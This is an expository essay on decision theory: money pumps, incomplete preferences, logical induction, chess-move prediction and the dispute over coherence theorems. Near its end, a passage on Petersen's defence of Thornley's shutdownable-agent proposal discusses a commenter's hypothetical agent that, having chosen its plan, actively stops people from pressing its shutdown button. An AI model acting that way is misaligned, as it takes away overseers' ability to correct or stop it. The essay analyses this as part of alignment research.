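The best-known model of what returns should be is the capital asset pricing model (CAPM). It measures the risk of a share by its beta, which is roughly how strongly the share moves with the whole market. If a safe investment returns 2% a year and the market returns 7% on average, a share with a beta of 1.2 should return

2 + 1.2 × (7 − 2) = 8%.

An investor who earned 8% from such shares beat the market average by one percentage point, but according to the CAPM, that extra return only compensated for the extra risk. Whether the record counts as a success or a failure therefore depends on the benchmark.

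Now suppose these shares returned 11%. Either investors mistakenly priced the shares too low, or the shares carried some other risk that the CAPM leaves out. Perhaps the companies tend to fail in recessions, when their shareholders are also losing their jobs, so investors demand three more percentage points of return. Economists have found evidence against the combination of efficiency and the CAPM. Institutional Investor's *the great divide over market efficiency* explains that such evidence doesn't show whether efficiency, the CAPM, or both are wrong. Fama called this the joint hypothesis problem.

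When an observer tries to exploit an agent, the scoring function plays the same role as the CAPM in tests of market efficiency. If the observer sees the fruit trader pay 3p to recover its apple, that is evidence against the combined claim that the trader is unexploitable and doesn't value variety, but the observer can't tell which part to reject. A failed attempt is also ambiguous, because the trader may have refused the offers out of good sense or because it didn't want the goods.

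A joint test can still be a serious test. If economists could invent a new risk for every share, any set of prices would look efficient, just as any behaviour looks unexploitable under a scoring function fitted to it. A model of returns is testable because it must price many shares using the same few risks. In *Efficient Markets and Empirical Finance*, Cochrane and Moskowitz rank Fama's joint hypothesis result as at least as important as his definition of efficiency. It leads them to ask how much of the variation in returns can be explained by compensation for risk. An observer of the fruit trader could similarly require a single value placed on variety to explain its dealings in fruit, hats and books.

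Some errors would be too large to explain away under any plausible model. Arbital's comparison between efficient agents and markets gives the example of predictable 10% changes in the prices of large companies within a month. Someone who could reliably profit from a 10% rise every month would more than triple their money in a year, and no ordinary risk would account for a return that large. An observer looking only for errors of this size therefore doesn't need to know the exact scoring function.

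Careful timing can also reduce the dependence on a model. Econlib's *Eugene Fama* describes a test that uses bets on football matches at half-time, when betting continues but no new information arrives because play has stopped. If the odds already reflect the first half, they should not drift predictably during the break. Similarly, an observer could make the fruit trader three offers within a minute. If the trader still traded in a circle, a change of appetite would be an unlikely explanation. A taste for variety could still explain it, just as the football test still assumes that the people betting want to win money.

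### Unexploitable by a class of traders

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) studies a reasoner that must assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The paper replaces the single observer with an infinite class of observers and proves that such a reasoner can be unexploitable by the whole class.

A reasoner with limited time can't fully satisfy the laws of probability. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows logically from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, so the laws require the reasoner to be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. Anyone who hasn't calculated the digit will break this rule, and someone who has can win money from them. Traders with unlimited time can therefore exploit any reasoner whose time is limited.

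Garrabrant and colleagues treat the reasoner's probabilities as prices. Each day, the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for a share in every statement. A share is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A slow process of deduction proves more theorems over time. Traders see the history of prices and decide what to buy and sell. A trader exploits the reasoner if its profits can grow without limit while its possible losses never exceed a fixed amount.

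The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. "Efficiently computable" means that the time the trader needs to work out its strategy for day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) notes that this limit isn't essential to the definition. With a stricter limit, the reasoner has fewer traders to guard against, so it can run faster but may be less intelligent.

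A reasoner that always gives a 50% chance that the next unknown digit of π is a 7 shows how the criterion constrains beliefs. A trader can charge it 50 cents for a share that pays $1 if the digit is a 7, wait until someone calculates the digit, and then do the same for the next one. About one digit in ten is a 7, so the trader pays out 10 cents per share on average and keeps 40. The trader doesn't need to know which digits are 7s. To avoid unlimited losses to such traders, the reasoner has to bring its price close to 10 cents.

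Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist and can run on a computer, and they derive many other properties from the same criterion. For instance, if one statement implies another, the reasoner's final probability for the second is at least as high as for the first. So the reasoner's beliefs become consistent in the long run, although the criterion is defined only in terms of traders with limited time.

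Like the poker strategy's guarantee, this one covers opponents nobody has met, but it concerns only the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues also say that their algorithm is impractical. Since the criterion forbids only unlimited profits, a logical inductor could lose a million dollars to a trader before it learned better. Changing its prices on any finite number of days does not affect whether it satisfies the criterion, so a thousand days of observation would not show whether a reasoner was a logical inductor, whether the attacks on it failed or succeeded. Garrabrant and colleagues could establish the guarantee only because they had designed the reasoner and could prove theorems about it.

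They also fixed the score by stipulating that a true statement pays $1. The reasoner need not want money, because the payments only measure its errors. This works for beliefs, but a similar guarantee for preferences would face the same difficulty as Pettigrew's argument, because the preferences being examined would have to supply the score.

### Predicting chess moves

Researchers have tested how well one can predict chess players' moves by expecting good ones. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, measured how often programs could predict the move a person played. They sorted games from the website Lichess into nine groups by player rating, from 1100 to 1900. After they removed the openings and any moves made with less than 30 seconds left, each group had about 500,000 positions.

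They tested two chess engines designed to win and one program designed to imitate people. Stockfish searches through possible continuations, and they tested 15 versions that searched to different depths. Leela learned by playing against itself, and they tested eight versions of different strengths. They adapted Leela's network to make Maia, the program that imitates people. They trained nine versions of Maia, each on 12 million human games from one rating group, to predict the next human move instead of the best move.

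Stockfish matched the human move in 33–41% of positions, and the best version of Leela reached 46%. Maia's accuracy ranged from 46%, when a version trained on 1900-rated players predicted the moves of 1100-rated players, to 52.9%. Letting Maia search ahead, which normally helps a program find stronger moves, made it 5–10 percentage points less accurate.

Among the versions of Stockfish, though, the strongest best predicted the moves of players at almost every level. Limiting how far Stockfish looked ahead made it easier to beat but didn't make its mistakes resemble human ones. Someone who had only Stockfish would therefore do well to expect strong moves, even from players who often failed to find them. This supports the comment about the weak chess player, which claimed only that such a player might lack a better model. Building Maia, which is a better model, took millions of recorded games.

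Stockfish, however, goes wrong by predicting moves that people can't find, because it searches much further ahead than they do, whereas the beginner in the comment can't find the moves that the opponent will play. Comparisons between the programs come closer to the beginner's situation. Stockfish looking one step ahead picked the same move as Stockfish looking 15 steps ahead in 45% of positions, far more often than random guessing among the thirty or so legal moves in a typical position would. But the version of Maia trained on 1900-rated players agreed with the stronger Stockfish slightly more often, in 46% of positions, even though it isn't designed to find the best move.

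Tang and colleagues tested the programs on three groups of players in their work on Maia-2, which uses one network for players of every level. The table gives the percentage of moves each program predicted correctly.

| Program | Skilled players | Advanced players | Masters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, 15 steps | 36.9 | 39.8 | 44.6 |
| Strongest Leela | 40.0 | 44.3 | 47.8 |
| Maia trained on 1100-rated players | 51.5 | 49.1 | 45.9 |
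| Maia trained on 1900-rated players | 48.5 | 52.3 | 53.2 |
| Maia-2 | 51.7 | 54.2 | 53.9 |

Expecting masters to play like 1100-rated players worked slightly better than expecting them to play like Stockfish. A real beginner would probably do worse than the 1100 version of Maia, because Maia learned what such players typically do and so leaves out many of their individual blunders. None of these experiments had weak players predict strong ones, so the example in the comment is plausible but untested.

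Later models have improved the predictions further. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which predicted 57.1% of moves in a set of 884,049 positions. On the same positions, the original Maia reached 51.6%, Maia-2 reached 52.0%, and Allie, a much larger model, reached 55.9%. Maia-3 generally predicts stronger players more accurately. In tests reported in *Matilda* (2026), its accuracy rose from 52.1% for players rated 900–1200 to 61.2% for those rated 2500–2800, but fell to 58.0% above that.

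The quality of move an observer should expect also depends on what the observer can see. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, built a model that takes account of the players' clocks. Under Maia-3's own test conditions, which exclude hurried moves, the new model correctly predicted 57.88% of players' moves and Maia-3 predicted 57.46%. With hurried moves and faster games included, the new model predicted 56.79% and Maia-3 predicted 55.45%.

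Dziwniel and Lu also trained two smaller models that were nearly identical, except that only one received the clock as input. When people had less than 5% of their time left, they blundered on 11.6% of moves. In the same positions, the model with the clock blundered on 11.4% of moves and the model without it on 9.5%. An observer who couldn't see the clock would expect these players to blunder less often than they did.

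The beginner's simple model is still useful because it helps the beginner avoid plans that work only if the opponent misses something obvious. A researcher with Maia-3 has a different model of the same opponent, and both the beginner and the researcher may be using the best model available to them. But the opponent's preferences don't depend on who is observing, so we can't infer them from a model that varies with the observer. Maia-3 predicts moves without any information about what the players want.

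## If an agent is known to be unexploitable, must it maximise utility?

Even if an observer knows what an agent prefers, and knows that no series of trades can leave it worse off by those preferences, the agent may not be an expected utility maximiser. For example, an agent that never trades avoids such losses whatever it prefers.

### Refusing every trade

Suppose an agent has ten peppers and ten mushrooms, wants more of both and refuses every offer. It is unexploitable, because nobody can drain its stock. But suppose a dealer offers it one pepper for one mushroom, and then two mushrooms for one pepper. Accepting both offers would leave it with ten peppers and eleven mushrooms, so its strategy of refusing is dominated. A maximiser that liked mushrooms and knew both offers were coming would accept them.

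These trades come from a dialogue that Soares wrote up after talking to John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher. Wentworth argued that we can't infer that a system has a utility function from the fact that nobody can pump resources out of it, unless we also assume that it doesn't pass up certain gains. Soares agreed, and admitted that he had sometimes blurred the difference.

They disagreed about how many systems meet this extra condition. Wentworth accepted that competition makes systems hard to drain of resources, but he saw no equally strong pressure on them to take every certain gain. He described a market in which Alice and Bob must both agree to any deal. One offer would take a pepper from Alice and give Bob two mushrooms, so Alice refuses. Another would give Alice three peppers and take two mushrooms from Bob, so Bob refuses. If they had accepted both, Alice would have gained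 two peppers and Bob would have lost nothing.

Soares replied that competent traders would accept both offers and Alice would give Bob one of her extra peppers. He expected very capable AI systems to find such arrangements too. But he acknowledged that many existing systems are even worse at taking guaranteed gains than at avoiding money pumps. Missing out on a mushroom is as bad as losing one, but a trader who profits from another's loss has a reason to cause it again, so competing agents may suffer for their losses sooner than for their missed gains.

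### Options that an agent can't compare

Alice and Bob's market has no preference for or against deals that help one of them and hurt the other. A single agent can lack preferences in the same way. Thornley imagines someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, who prefers neither. If the two were equal in value to that person, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg. But they may still have no preference between the album and the egg with a dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and completeness rules it out.

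Let A be the egg, A− the egg less a dollar, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A−, but has no preference between B and either of them. If a lack of preference meant equal utility, then U(A) = U(B) = U(A−), which contradicts U(A) > U(A−).

Two utility functions together can do what one can't.

| Option | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| A, the egg | 3 | 2 |
| A−, the egg less a dollar | 2 | 1 |
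| B, the album | 1 | 3 |

If the agent prefers one option to another only when both functions rank it higher, it has exactly the preferences described. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026) derives a possibly infinite family of utility functions for agents with incomplete preferences. It quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann, who thought completeness was perhaps the most questionable of the axioms.

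*Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) reports a common defence of completeness: "people, in the end, make choices". But someone who has to choose between the egg and the album can toss a coin without thinking them equally valuable.

Adding a dollar is also an imperfect test for a gap. Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but can tell one from three and prefers three. If the drinker cares only about taste, three lumps are better than one, yet neither is better or worse than two. This pattern meets the test for a gap even though the drinker is indifferent in both comparisons and the preferences violate transitivity rather than completeness. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, work out exactly which rationality conditions must hold for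 such a test to reveal incompleteness.

### A rule that prevents the loss

Suppose the agent owns the egg. A dealer offers to swap it for the album, and then to swap the album back for the egg if the agent pays a dollar. The agent has no preference against either swap, so it may accept both and end up with the same egg and a dollar less. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested this pump in 1997. It differs from the fruit trader's cycle because the agent's preferences allow the loss but don't require it.

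Thornley's remedy is a rule that the agent never chooses anything worse than an option it has already turned down. When the agent swaps the egg for the album, it turns down the egg, so it won't then swap the album for the egg less a dollar, which is worse than the egg. It may end up with either the egg or the album, but it won't lose the dollar. Its preferences are as incomplete as before. If it had never owned the egg, it could still choose either the album or the egg less a dollar.

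An agent that follows the rule never has to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming and it can think ahead. Suppose it has turned down X and must now choose between Y, which is worse than X, and Z. Under the rule, it must take Z. This would go against its preferences if Z were worse than Y, but then Z would also be worse than X, and an agent that foresaw being left with two options worse than X would have taken X.

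Without foresight, an agent can end up where the rule forbids every option. If the album burns and the dealer then offers the egg less a dollar, the rule forbids accepting, because that is worse than the egg. It also forbids refusing, because that leaves the agent with nothing, which is worse than the egg too. In a later comment, Thornley said he had become less convinced that we should assume advanced artificial agents will know their trades in advance.

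A more cautious agent would trade only for something it prefers to what it has, a policy Wentworth once suggested. This policy blocks Chang's pump but has the same fault as refusing every trade. If the dealer offers the album for the egg, and then the egg plus a dollar for the album, the agent refuses the first swap and never gets the dollar. Wentworth and David Lorell conclude in *Why not subagents* that an agent with an undominated strategy must be maximising utility.

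Thornley replied that they had considered only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences. Under their rule, any of the agent's utility functions can veto a trade, and the agent doesn't look ahead. An agent that did look ahead would see that it could end up with the egg, the album, or the egg plus a dollar. It could rule out the egg because the egg plus a dollar is better, and then choose either of the others.

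### Gustafsson's money pump for completeness

Gustafsson agrees that Chang's pump is a poor way to make money, because the agent might keep the album. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, he builds another pump, in which a prudent agent with a gap is certain to pay. In terms of the egg and the album, the agent owns the egg and may receive up to four offers. Each offer comes only if the agent has refused the previous ones, and no more follow once it accepts.

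| Offer | What the agent has if it accepts |
|---|---|
| 1 | the egg less $1 |
| 2 | the egg less $2 |
| 3 | the album |
| 4 | the album less $1 |

If it refuses all four, it keeps the egg and pays nothing. But suppose the agent reasons backwards from the last offer and avoids any choice that might lead to something worse but can't lead to anything better.

- At offer 4, it might take the album less $1 or keep the egg, because it can't compare them.
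- At offer 3, refusing might lead to the album less $1, which is worse than the album, and can't lead to anything it prefers to the album. It would therefore accept.
- At offer 2, it is in effect choosing between the egg less $2 and the album. It can't compare these either, so it might take either.
- At offer 1, refusing might lead to the egg less $2, and can't lead to anything it prefers to the egg less $1. It therefore accepts, and pays a dollar for an egg it could have kept.

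Among other things, the argument assumes what Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach, not on what it has passed up. Thornley's rule violates this assumption and so blocks the pump. An agent that has refused the album won't accept the album less $1, so if it refuses offer 3, it keeps the egg. An agent that has refused to pay $1 won't pay $2 either. Refusing offer 1 therefore leads to the egg or the album, and the agent has no reason to pay.

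Gustafsson considers an option already passed up to be a sunk cost, which should have no bearing on the present choice. This is a serious argument about what is rational, but it has less force as a prediction about AI, because a program can easily keep a list of the options it has turned down. *On Money-Pump Arguments*, an essay on a personal website, points out that Gustafsson's whole series of arguments assumes separability, and that "updateless" agents, which choose a plan for every contingency in advance and then follow it, don't satisfy this assumption.

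Separability also matters for the independence axiom. The person with Allais preferences who paid a cent to move a switch, and another to move it back, could have decided at the start to leave it alone. Someone who keeps to that plan still has Allais preferences and loses nothing.

### Does the agent end up as a maximiser anyway?

Thornley's critics suspect that an agent following his rule will gradually come to act as if its preferences were complete. Suppose it once turned down the egg plus a dollar to have the album. It will now always refuse to swap the album for the egg. With a long enough memory, it may look just like an agent that prefers albums to eggs.

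Uncertainty adds to the pressure. In an example from Soares's dialogue, a market will receive one of two offers, with equal probability. Either Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1, or the reverse. If each of them can veto a deal after seeing it, they will refuse both offers. If they agree in advance to accept whichever offer comes, each can expect to gain

0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1 = $499,999.50.

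The same reasoning applies to a single agent with two utility functions, if a plan is better on average by both. If the agent can also choose between plans by tossing a coin, the supporting weights from the hospital example apply, and any undominated plan maximises some weighted sum

*w* × U₁ + (1 − *w*) × U₂.

This sum is itself a utility function, so an expected utility maximiser could have chosen the plan. But the agent's preferences don't determine *w*. With the numbers above, the egg scores 2 + *w* and the album 3 − 2*w*, so the egg scores higher if *w* is more than a third, and the album if it is less. One commenter described such an agent as roughly picking a utility function at random and then acting on it.

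Sami Petersen, in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, denies that this makes the agent's preferences complete. He proposes a rule similar to Thornley's, called Dynamic Strong Maximality. The agent considers the plans that are acceptable when it chooses, and picks any that none of the others previously beat. Petersen assumes that the agent's preferences contain no cycle with a strict preference, and proves that an agent following the rule never ends up with an outcome worse than another it could have planned for. The proof covers missed gains as well as losses. It holds when the agent reasons backwards from later choices, even if it is uncertain about the world.

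Petersen replies to the critics that we shouldn't confuse what an agent does with what it had to do. He imagines a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule has set off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could equally well have set off towards the water.

He also considers agents that discover new options along the way. Suppose an agent's options fall into classes, and it can compare any two options in the same class but none in different classes. Then at least one option from each class, such as the best available egg and the best available album, will always remain open to arbitrary choice. But many gaps don't fit this pattern. If an egg plus $1 million would be better than the album, the agent can compare that option with both the plain egg and the album, even though it can't compare those two with each other. The options then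 don't divide into separate classes, so the result doesn't apply.

A reader commenting on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that an agent following the rule still completes its preferences, just at the start, when it picks its plan. The objection matters because Petersen was defending a proposal by Thornley to use preferential gaps to build AI systems that let people shut them down. The commenter imagined an agent that could permissibly plan for someone to press its shutdown button or for nobody to press it. If it happened to choose the second plan, it would then actively stop people from pressing the button, even though it could have chosen the first.

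Both of them can be right. The agent's preferences contain a gap that a single utility function can't represent, but someone who watches it carry out one plan may see only what a maximiser would do. To see the difference, an observer would have to restart the agent and offer it new choices. An agent that was indifferent between the egg and the album would never choose the egg minus a dollar over the album, but an agent with a gap might.

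### The dispute over "coherence theorems"

Thornley's post also started an argument about what researchers had claimed. He uses "coherence theorem" to mean a proof that any agent that can't be represented as an expected utility maximiser is liable to pursue a dominated strategy. He examined the theorems that AI safety researchers usually cite and concluded that none of them proves this. The best known, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's representation theorem, isn't about dominated strategies. Dutch book theorems constrain beliefs but not preferences. The complete class theorem assumes that the agent has complete and transitive preferences over outcomes.

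Rohin Shah replied with a small theorem. Suppose an agent has a price for every move from one possible world to another, positive if it would pay to move and negative if someone would have to pay it, and that no round trip costs it money overall. Then if it would pay to go from the first world to the second, and from the second to the third, it must demand payment to go back to the first. If it would pay 2p for each of the first two moves, it must demand at least 4p for the last, since otherwise the round trip would be a money pump.

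This theorem does infer something about preferences from the absence of money pumps. But as Shah himself pointed out, it assumes completeness by giving the agent a price for every move. Thornley added that ruling out cycles is much weaker than showing that the agent maximises expected utility.

Yudkowsky thought the missing step was easy to supply. If an agent can't compare two goods, a dealer can swap them in whichever direction helps to complete a money pump, and the agent won't object. Combining this argument with the complete class theorem would give the theorem that Thornley said didn't exist. Thornley answered that an agent following his rule would object when it was about to lose. Yudkowsky also pointed out that a rock escapes the complete class theorem by having no preferences. He asked for an example of something powerful that neither looks like a maximiser nor pursues dominated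 strategies.

Shah and Thornley agree that an agent with complete and transitive preferences must be representable as an expected utility maximiser to avoid strategies that are dominated in the complete class theorem's sense. Shah thinks it is normal for plain English summaries to leave out some of a theorem's assumptions, and that it is more important to show that AI will have goals at all. Thornley thinks leaving out completeness is a serious omission, because it is a large part of what the argument was supposed to establish. His complaint is fair, since a forecaster can't simply assume completeness. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still presents von Neumann and Morgenstern's result as the classical coherence theorem.

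### Paying a penny to avoid any risk

Even an agent that can compare any two options, and never takes a certain loss or misses a certain gain, may violate continuity. Bales describes an agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but would rather have B for certain than any gamble between A and C, however small the chance of C. If C is a disaster, such an agent will pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of it, a 1% risk, a 0.1% risk and so on without end.

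Bales calls this quasi-exploitation, because the agent pays a fixed price for a benefit that can be arbitrarily small. But it is not a true money pump, because paying the penny lowers the chance of disaster and so is not a certain loss.

By contrast, an expected utility maximiser that values every penny equally, and considers the disaster as bad as losing *L* pennies, will pay a penny to remove a risk only if the risk's probability is greater than 1/*L*. If *L* is a trillion, the agent won't pay a penny to remove a risk of one in ten trillion. No finite *L* is large enough to make it pay to remove every risk, however small.

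Such an agent can still have orderly preferences. It might rank prospects by their chance of disaster, and consider its average wealth only to break ties. Nobody can pump this agent, because every trade it pays for moves it up this ranking, so no series of trades can return it to its original position with less money. But money might seldom affect its choices, since almost anything it did would slightly change the chance of disaster.

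Bales thinks an AGI might plausibly have preferences like these. A system designed to promote wellbeing might treat the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad, and pay a fixed sum to avoid any chance of it. A fraudster who asked for £100 to prevent infinite suffering wouldn't necessarily get the money, because the system would consider whether the fraudster was lying and whether the £100 could do more good elsewhere. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for departing from the standard theory, with both incomplete preferences and utilities on a scale where some values are too large for any number of small ones to match.

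### The search for a general theorem

After reading Thornley's post, the LessWrong user Valdes tried to put the claim about dominated strategies in a provable form. *Let's look for coherence theorems* describes a game with one player, who has a perfect memory and takes infinitely many turns. A hidden state contains everything the player is uncertain about, such as the results of future dice rolls. Each turn, the player receives some information about this state and acts. The state and the actions together determine the outcome. The player's preferences between outcomes must be transitive, but the player needn't be able to compare every pair of outcomes.

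As in Wald's theorem, one strategy dominates another if it does at least as well in every hidden state and better in some. A strategy maximises utility if it is best for some probabilities over the hidden states and some utilities that respect the player's preferences. Valdes conjectured that every strategy that doesn't maximise utility is dominated.

A simple game shows that this is false. The hidden state is a whole number, and the player can either pass or name a number. Naming the hidden number leads to a bad outcome, naming any other number leads to a good one, and passing leads to something in between. Passing isn't dominated, because naming any given number is worse than passing when that number is the hidden one.

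But no utility maximiser would pass. Let *a* be how much better the good outcome is than passing, and *b* how much worse the bad one is. Naming a number that has probability *p* of being the hidden one is better than passing if

*p* < *a* / (*a* + *b*).

Suppose the bad outcome is death and the good one is a cookie, and the player considers *b* a million times as large as *a*. Then *p* must be below one in 1,000,001. The probabilities of all the numbers can't add up to more than one, so at most 1,000,001 numbers fail this test, and the player can always name one that passes.

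Someone who passes refuses every risk, however small, much like the agent that pays a penny to avoid any chance of disaster. The example needs infinitely many hidden states. With only a thousand equally likely numbers, passing would maximise utility for any player who considered *b* more than 999 times as large as *a*.

One commenter objected that the definition of dominance was too generous to the player who passes, since turning down every good bet just because it could go wrong seems like a mistake. Valdes replied that we can't call a bet good without odds, and that the theorem was supposed to show why an agent should have odds at all. The commenter also guessed that undominated strategies get closer to utility maximisation as the environment gets more complex, but neither had a proof.

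The conjecture may hold for narrower classes of games. According to *Let's look for coherence theorems*, the complete class theorem settles the case where only the player's first action matters. Valdes didn't know whether the conjecture holds for games with a fixed limit on the number of turns, and found no answer in the literature.

### Can behaviour confirm the extra assumptions?

Completeness is especially hard to check from behaviour. Gustafsson observes that if we replaced every case of indifference in a maximiser's preferences with a gap, the agent would be no easier to exploit. Only the test of adding or removing a dollar gives the distinction between indifference and a gap any practical meaning. Changeable choices don't settle whether preferences are complete. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) notes that one could treat them as random fluctuations around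 complete preferences, although people's choices also change systematically with the framing of the options. *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?* (Ribeiro and Cajueiro, 2025) shows that without completeness, testing whether someone's choices fit a preference becomes computationally hard and may even require infinite data.

The other assumptions are easier to test, but an observer usually has to know something about the agent's values or its memory as well.

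| Extra assumption | What it adds to unexploitability | Could behaviour alone confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes every certain gain | Rules out the agent that refuses every trade | No. A missed gain can refute it, but only if we know what the agent values |
| Its preferences are complete | Replaces a family of utility functions with a single ranking | No. An agent with gaps can behave like a maximiser while it follows one plan |
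| Options it has passed up don't affect later choices | Makes Gustafsson's pump work against an agent with gaps, and supports the argument for independence | Only in part, by offering the same choice after different histories |
| Some risk of any disaster is small enough to accept | Allows ordinary numbers to serve as utilities | Only one disaster at a time. Accepting a small risk confirms it, but refusing one proves nothing, because the agent might accept a smaller one |
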